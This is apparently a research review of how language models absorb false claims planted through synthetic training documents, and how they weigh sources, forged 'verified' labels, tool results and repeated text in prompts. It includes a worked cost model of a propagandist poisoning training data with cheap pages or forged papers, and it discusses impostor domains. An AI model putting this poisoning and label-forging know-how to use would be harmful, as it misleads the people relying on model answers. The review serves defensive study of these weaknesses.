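| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

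A model can repeat a claim without relying on it, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth. One of their false claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tested whether the model would apply this without being asked about it directly by having it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the claim by telling the model that somebody had just trained it on something false, asking it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns.

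In most of these tests, the models kept treating the planted facts as true, except for the egregious facts. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly rejected it when asked to criticise a text about it. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference. The model reversed its initial position in no more than about a tenth of its answers, and when it did so on the more plausible facts, it usually switched from the truth to the falsehood.

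The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. In the strictest version, which used a smaller Llama model, the probes identified most of the planted claims as false, but they missed every claim about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. A probe that flags a planted claim may be detecting something other than the model's disbelief, such as the odd vocabulary of synthetic documents.

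More plausible false facts were easier to plant. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60 percent of the variation in success between facts on most measures. The model usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to adopt a false fact, and more documents helped with egregious ones. These results suggest that a false claim about a recent, little-known event is much easier to plant than one that contradicts a textbook.

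Slocum and colleagues then labelled every document as false. They used either a short label, which described the document as synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false," or a longer one that also listed the false parts. Both labels weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The model still learned claims from documents that it could identify as untrustworthy when asked.

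One kind of warning did work, an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. When the team trained the model on conversations that began with this instruction and later removed it, the model no longer asserted the facts. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not prevent it. A propagandist's web page would carry no such instruction, and a developer who could identify the page to add one could delete the page instead.

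The names attached to a claim also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues produced versions of the documents that cited well-known people and institutions, convincing fictional ones, or none, and the model adopted the false facts about equally often. On some tests, it adopted them less often when everyday language replaced technical language, but this also made the documents more generic, so the team could not tell which change caused the drop.

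### Why the results differ

In the experiments with tags and newspaper styles, sources disagreed with one another, and one source's claims fitted the rest of the training text better. In the *Believe It or Not* experiment, all 40,000 documents about the false fact supported it. The model had learned contrary facts in its original training, but nothing in the new training contradicted the false fact, so a preference for some sources over others would have little effect.

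The number of documents may also have hidden a small effect. After 40,000 documents, belief was already close to its maximum on direct questions, so a famous name could not have increased it much. Repeating the comparison with about 2,000 documents, when belief was only starting to appear, would be a more sensitive test.

The two bodies of work are more consistent about explicit labels than they seem. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", without first training the model on how reliable each one was. The model learned "is" statements better than "is not" statements when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on the person's other attributes, so even a plain denial gave only partial protection. A model may need to see many examples of a warning attached to false claims before the warning changes how it learns.

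Consistency between documents mattered more than credentials. Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor documents and found that making them agree with the false story and state it more clearly helped much more than making them look realistic. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers a possible reason. Training rewards a model for finding patterns that make text easier to predict. A coherent set of false claims has such a pattern, unlike unrelated errors, so training is less likely to lead the model to reject it.

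Scattered errors also split the probability that a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose that half the documents give the correct answer and the rest are divided equally among ten wrong answers. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. It would favor the correct answer even though it had learned nothing about which sources to trust. A propagandist who repeats the same false answer every time avoids this split.

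### A tag that vouches for any claim

A model can also learn to accept whatever appears in a particular part of its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes training Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated the fact inside a special tag. The training data also included some true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The researchers then put new false facts in the tag and counted the answers that relied on them without mentioning where they came from.

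The original model did this 9 percent of the time on simple questions. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and to 86 percent after 10,000. The model had therefore learned a general rule rather than a list of facts, and more varied examples strengthened the rule. The model backed down more easily under pressure than one trained directly on documents about one false fact.

The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. These words almost disappeared when a false fact was in the tag, and became less common when it was elsewhere in the system prompt. So some of the model's acceptance of claims in the tag seems to have spread to the rest of the system prompt.

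The experiment tested a trusted position in the prompt rather than a trusted publisher. An outsider could exploit such a rule only by getting text into that position. The experiment had no unreliable tag for comparison, and it did not test whether the model would learn more from new training documents with the tag. It does show how broad a rule can become when training documents consistently agree with a mark, which would be a concern if developers marked some of their training data as reliable.

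### Web addresses in the training text

Pretraining text usually comes without its web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model could use the domain name to predict the text but was not trained to predict the domain name itself. They left the domain names out for the last 10 percent of training so that the model would also work without them.

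A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or that the addresses may just help it organise the corpus without judging quality. Their tests fit both explanations. Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well, so the model did not need to recognise the name Wikipedia, but it could still have learned that documents with a certain string were useful.

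Addresses also affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Addresses that Gao and colleagues invented, such as factquizmaster.com, improved scores on other tests. The model evidently drew on the words in the address as well as the site's track record, if it had one, so a plausible domain name could give a new site some credibility.

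Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, confirmed part of the benefit. When test prompts included five worked examples, their model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same (46.9 and 46.7 percent). Fan and colleagues also tried Gao's schedule, which leaves out addresses at the end of training, but did not reproduce its gains. Differences in data, models and testing software may explain this.

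They also attached an educational quality score to each document, but this did not speed up training. This is weak evidence against the idea that labelling the good text is enough to make a model learn better.

Neither team tested whether models learn which sources to trust. Their benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, and neither team planted conflicting claims on sites with different records of accuracy. Gao's model scored 38.5 percent on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 35.2 percent for the ordinary model, but an ordinary model trained on more text scored 37.8 percent. A proper test would plant the same invented claim under a reliable site's address in one training run and an unreliable site's address in another, then ask both models about the claim without giving any address.

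### Ten thousand pages or twenty forged papers

A toy calculation shows why source trust could either help or hurt a propagandist. All the weights and prices here are invented. Suppose that a model gives each ordinary web page a weight of 0.01 and each journal article a weight of 5. Then 10,000 pages about linden tea and kidney stones have the same total weight as 20 forged papers:

10,000 × 0.01 = 20 × 5 = 100

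The crude formula for competing claims can use these weights instead of counting documents:

P(false) = W_false / (W_false + W_true)

W_false and W_true are the total weights of the false and true text. Suppose 19 genuine papers and 500 ordinary pages correctly report that the tea does not prevent kidney stones. Their total weight is 19 × 5 + 500 × 0.01 = 100, so either the 10,000 pages or the 20 forged papers would raise the probability of the false claim to one half. If the model treated all documents equally, 519 of those pages would be enough.

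Now suppose that getting an ordinary page into the corpus costs $1. Without weighting, the attack costs $519. With weighting, the propagandist can choose between 10,000 pages for $10,000 and 20 papers at whatever price a forgery costs. In general, the cheapest attack costs

C = W_true × min(c_page / w_page, c_paper / w_paper)

where c is the cost of one document and w is its weight. The second column of the table uses the example above. The third assumes that no genuine paper covers the subject, so the only accurate text is the 500 ordinary pages, with a total weight of 5.

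| Cost of one forged paper | Cheapest attack against 19 papers and 500 pages | Cheapest attack against 500 pages alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $200 | $10 |
| $26 | $520 | $26 |
| $100 | $2,000 | $100 |
| $500 | $10,000 | $500 |
| $2,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Any price, without weighting | $519 | $500 |

When genuine papers exist, weighting protects the model only if a forged paper costs more than about $26. If a forged paper costs $10, weighting cuts the cost of the attack by more than half. If it costs $500 or more, forgery is no longer worthwhile, and the propagandist has to buy pages instead, at about 19 times the original cost.

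When no genuine paper exists, weighting never helps the model. Planted and honest pages have the same low weight, so an attacker still needs 500 planted pages, but a single forged paper can now outweigh as many honest pages as those 500 could without weighting. This applies to the many subjects that ordinary people write about but scholars don't, such as consumer products, local events and minor folk remedies. In a complete data void, the false claim has no competition, so the model learns it whatever its source, though weighting could still affect how many documents that takes.

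The measured preferences are far smaller than the 500-to-one ratio in this example. Newspaper style beat social media style in about 61 percent of Li and Cao's tests. If that score were a probability in the same formula, a newspaper article would have only about 1.5 times the weight of a social media post, and a propagandist would need roughly 6,700 fake articles to match 10,000 posts. At that ratio, imitating newspaper style would only modestly help somebody who already publishes in bulk. A developer's sampling rules can increase the advantage by repeating pages with high quality scores.

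### How hard the signs are to forge

No published experiment seems to have tested the complete attack, in which a model learns to trust a source during pretraining and an attacker then uses that source, or a copy of it, to plant a falsehood. Experiments on separate parts of the attack still give some idea of which signs of trustworthiness would be easy to fake.

Imitating the formal style of a trusted source adds little to the cost of planting a false claim. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents on one false fact, including imitation news reports and academic papers, for about $80, or a fifth of a cent each. A cheaper model would have reduced the total to $16. Getting such text past crawlers and filters would cost more. Naming a famous institution is free, but fortunately the names had little effect.

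A web address is harder to fake if the developer takes it from the crawler's records. The Doppelgänger copy of Le Parisien at leparisien.ltd would not inherit leparisien.fr's track record, especially if the developer had replaced addresses with random strings. But an attacker can sometimes take over a trusted address or add text to its pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes this for lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots. Readers' comments, the route that Graf and colleagues studied, would also appear under a respected newspaper's address unless the developer separated them from the article.

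A good record takes longer to acquire, but a patient operator can build one by publishing accurate news. The Russian network that filled Facebook pages with legitimate news before Hungary's 2026 election used this method on human readers. A state news agency could do the same without forging anything, because most of its output is already routine and accurate, such as weather, sport and official appointments. A model that learned from that record might also accept the agency's occasional falsehoods. A single trust score for each source can't prevent this. The model would have to learn that the same agency is reliable about football and unreliable about the war, and none of these experiments tested whether models can do this.

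## How models weigh sources in the text they are given

Researchers can test how much a model trusts a source much more easily when the model reads a document than when it trains on one, because they only have to change a name in the prompt. These tests apply directly to retrieval. In recent experiments, models fail in two opposite ways. They repeat claims from sources they were told in the prompt not to trust, and they abandon correct answers when a wrong one has a label such as "verified", which anyone can type.

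### Using a bad source despite a warning

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models use good sources and ignore bad ones. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model could already know the answers. They had GPT-4o write about these in the style of Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan and a fan fiction site, and produce conspiratorial texts with no named source. They gave each document a matching web address and prompted the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

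The test has three tasks. In one, a single bad source answers the question and the model should say "I don't know". In another, a good and a bad source give different figures. In the last, the model writes a summary from both and should leave out anything found only in the bad one. These are the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, where there was one, was Britannica:

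| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradicting Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica over fan fiction, so it could tell them apart, but it still repeated the fan fiction when no other source answered the question. This is a small-scale example of a data void, a subject on which little reliable information is available. It fits the audits in which chatbots cited Pravda pages only on obscure subjects.

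Models that reason before answering generally did better, but reasoning didn't always help. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source", then put a grant programme from the story into its summary. Larger models in the same family did not reliably beat smaller ones.

In the contradiction task, Ahdritz and Kleiman counted any response without the correct answer as an error, including "I don't know", so the error rates can overstate how often a model stated something false. When they repeated the task with real news articles, each with an invented detail added, Gemini's error rate was 24 percent, but it declined to answer 22 percent of the time, so it seldom stated the false detail.

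In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how much a warning weakens a suggestion. They gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions, added a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", and sampled up to 500 answers to each question. The dog's opinion influenced the models about as much as a friend's, and one model wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A professor's opinion had more effect.

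The team measured the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. The dog raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average in the Qwen and Gemma models, enough to take an answer's probability from 25 to 71 percent.

They then told these two models how accurate the source was. If a source picks the right one of four options with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, Bayes' rule gives the correct shift:

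Δ = log(3r / (1 − r))

A source that is right 25 percent of the time is guessing, so its suggestion should have no effect. At 5 percent the shift should be −1.85, because the source's suggestion is evidence against the answer, and at 95 percent it should be +4.04. These two shifts should differ by 5.89, but they differed by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at zero, which should have ruled the answer out. But they moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative information when it was stated more plainly.

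A source introduced as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised an answer's log-odds by about 0.44 on average, enough to take its probability from 25 to 34 percent. The researchers also put suggestions in a mock retrieved web page. An explicit warning not to trust the page reduced the suggestions' effect by 1 to 2 units but left it well above zero. These models have only about 2 to 4 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for leading commercial models.

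### Labels that anyone can type

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note that gave a wrong answer without evidence: "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]." In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note overturned between 45 and 88 percent of the correct answers. Only Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted it. Among the five open models, notes with hedged wording overturned the fewest answers, and notes with the word "verified" overturned the most.

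The same wrong answer usually had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. That comparison is slightly unfair because the user was only "pretty sure". *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a similar audit, reports the same kind of flaw in its own prompts, where a student "guessed" an answer but other sources "chose" one. Kumar and Chopra removed the difference in wording by naming each speaker and then quoting an identical claim, and the gap remained in the three models they tested this way.

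Real brand names also influence models. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from six companies pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets over others, and they ranked the outlets similarly.

In a more realistic test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 news events. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names, so a right-leaning article was chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

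Such preferences can be sensible. The models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time for health papers but 19 percent for computer vision papers. But they respond to a name without checking who is using it. Khan and colleagues found that models usually ranked an outlet's web address much like its name if the two looked alike, and warn that impostors could exploit this. Doppelgänger's leparisien.ltd might therefore benefit from Le Parisien's reputation, although the researchers did not test forged addresses. They measured which article a model selects, and a model can select an article without accepting everything in it.

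Fact-checking systems often label each source HIGH or LOW for reliability. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped these labels on the evidence for 1,584 claims without changing the evidence itself. The swap changed 4 to 23 percent of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models and up to 50 percent from Veri-R1, a model trained specifically to verify claims.

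Many of these changes are defensible. One claim was that the American immigration agency had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's own site. When the site's rating fell from HIGH to LOW, the verdict changed from "supports" to "not enough information". Another change is much harder to defend. The verdict on a claim that mourners at a funeral had not practised social distancing changed from supported to refuted, with 95 percent confidence both times, because a Facebook post's rating had risen from LOW to HIGH. Outright reversals like this made up 13 to 40 percent of the changes in the main test.

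### Announced records and repeated tables

How a claim reaches a model can matter as much as the name attached to it. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a named item and allowed it to abstain. The only code given for the item was often wrong. When the code came in a tool result, the format in which software returns information to a model, Claude gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 in a repeat four days later. When an earlier message from the assistant stated the code instead, Claude never repeated it in 46 usable trials.

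A third experiment suggests that what looked like special trust in tool results may have more to do with being told to consult a record than with the record's format. The user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and told Claude to inspect both. Claude gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did. Nothing in the conversation contradicted the code, so using it was not an absurd mistake. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, Claude used the tool every time and answered all 144 questions correctly.

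Repetition is a bigger problem for anyone worried about bulk publishing. Schuster and colleagues showed 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and products. They measured how far naming the sources changed the probability of an answer A:

preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

The models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government source against social media users in three ways:

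| What supported the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from different users | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One copy of the table, with two users named above it | 6.2 points |

Repeating the text had nearly the same effect whether or not the repetition came from a second person, and it was enough to reverse the original preference. A search that returns one story from three Pravda addresses could mislead a model in the same way. Removing exact copies from the results would help, but it would miss reworded ones, as it does in a training corpus.

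### State media on disputed territory

Li and colleagues, who counted state media in web corpora, also tested how retrieving it affects models' answers. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in the languages of the countries involved. In one condition, a model read only articles from the country whose language matched the question, so a question in Russian about Crimea retrieved Russian state media. In another, it read articles from every country that claims the territory.

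In one experiment, giving models articles from one country's media moved their answers towards that country's claims, particularly when the articles were in English. English articles may be more partisan because they are written for foreigners, or models may be more easily influenced in English; the experiment could not separate these explanations. Combining articles from rival countries' media made answers more consistent between languages.

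State media also lowered the models' factual scores in 8 of 16 settings and raised them in 2, whereas retrieving Wikipedia raised them in 7 of 8. But these scores measure agreement with Wikipedia, which gives Wikipedia an advantage. Pooled state media produced the lowest scores, so a mixture of sources can make a model more consistent without bringing its answers closer to Wikipedia's. The experiment also changed the text and the source together, so it doesn't show whether the models responded to the arguments or to the outlets' names.

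### Why fixing one failure can worsen the other

A model taught to obey warnings relies more on labels, which gives more influence to anyone who can forge them. Teaching the model to ignore labels would protect it from forgery, but it would then ignore genuine warnings too.

The tests conflict on this point. A model that says "not enough information" whenever all its sources have low ratings would do very well on the first task of the SMeL Test, which requires a model to abstain when its only source is bad. Su and colleagues would count the same behaviour as a failure if raising the ratings made the model give a verdict, because they think ratings should change only a model's confidence and its decision to search further. They acknowledge that other rules are reasonable, so they report reversals separately.

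A simple calculation shows when labels are worth following. Suppose that two sources disagree, that a model follows the better-looking label with probability w, and that it otherwise judges the content and is right with probability c. If a fraction f of labels point to the false claim, then

accuracy = w(1 − f) + (1 − w)c

Following labels more often helps only if 1 − f is greater than c, in other words if the labels are right more often than the model's own judgement. With an invented value of 70 percent for c, the results are:

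| Misleading labels | Ignores labels | Follows them half the time | Always follows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 100% | 70% | 35% | 0% |

A developer who tests a model on ordinary web pages might get the result in the first row and train the model to rely on labels. If a propagandist then forges the label for every planted claim, the model's results on those subjects will match the last row, and a good average across all subjects would hide the damage.

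Warnings can also make a model less accurate, even when nothing is forged. In one version of Bronder's experiment, the tool result came in a wrapper that marked it "unchecked" and added other cautions. Claude still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, one more than before, but when the code was correct, Claude used it in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11. These are small numbers, and the wrapper changed ten fields at once, so the result does not show what the word "unchecked" would do by itself.

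### Remedies and their costs

Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore the models' original preferences. They had more success when they trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer as the original would have without the repeated table, and also prompted it to consider the sources' credibility.

When an unattributed claim appeared twice against a government source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model's preference for the government source without repetition also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the competing source was a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, but the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points. This stronger preference would help against a flood of social media posts but hurt if somebody had forged the government source.

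Su and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on each claim twice, once with the original ratings and once with them swapped, and rewarded the same correct verdict both times. In the main test, 7.8 percent of the 4-billion-weight model's confident verdicts changed with the ratings, compared with 8.9 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy held steady, and the model still adjusted its confidence when ratings changed. The drop came only from fewer switches to or from "not enough information", and outright reversals were as common as before.

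An extra reward for consistent verdicts lowered the rate further, to 7.3 percent, but made the model less responsive to low ratings when deciding whether to look for more evidence. Neither method detectably helped the 8-billion-weight model. Ordinary reinforcement learning had first raised the larger model's rate from 10.5 to 15.0 percent. Every training claim with a low-rated source was false, which may have taught the model to rely on the ratings.

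Simply stating the rule in the prompt backfired. The smaller model's rate rose from 8.9 to 20.0 percent, mostly because it abstained more often. The prompt had also advised it not to commit to an answer when all the evidence came from low-rated sources, so much of the increase came from following that advice.

Kumar and Chopra changed models' internal activity instead of retraining them. They found a pattern that appeared when a source endorsed an answer, and subtracted it while the model was responding. In Qwen3.5, the share of trivia questions on which the model followed a wrong "verified" source fell from 42.7 to 5.2 percent. The share fell by 16 to 30 points in three other models and barely changed in Gemma-4. But they did not test whether the models could still benefit from a correct source, so subtracting the pattern may have made the models disregard good sources too. They found no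 clear loss of general ability, but their tests were small enough to miss a drop of 6 to 14 points.

### From reading to training

These results don't show how a model would treat the same sources in its training data. When a model reads a search result, the source's name is beside the claim, and competing pages are often in the same prompt. Pretraining text usually doesn't include its web address, and Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that documents on the same subject seldom appear together, so the model may have only the writing style to judge a source by.

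The preferences may also develop too late to affect pretraining. Khan and colleagues found markedly different source preferences in two assistants built from the same base model with different post-training. A finished chatbot's preference for the BBC is therefore weak evidence that the BBC's articles had more influence during pretraining. The researchers also searched ten pretraining corpora for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News often appeared near the phrase but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often but ranked high.

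In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, a model learned claims from documents it could recognise as untrustworthy, so how a model judges a text when reading it can differ from what it learns from that text in training. The experiments with random tags tested only what models learned.

To test whether models weigh sources the same way in a prompt as in training, researchers could invent several hundred pairs of conflicting claims, assign them at random to real and forged sources, and measure which version a model prefers when both are in its prompt. They would then train fresh copies of the model on the same documents and ask about the claims with no document in the prompt. Random assignment would keep a source from being preferred merely because its claims were more plausible. The team should train some copies with the web addresses and others on the text alone, and vary the number of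 documents behind each claim to compare the effects of repetition and reputation. They would also have to test the models before and after post-training. If models prefer the same sources in both settings, a prompt test that requires no training could predict which forged sources are dangerous in a corpus.
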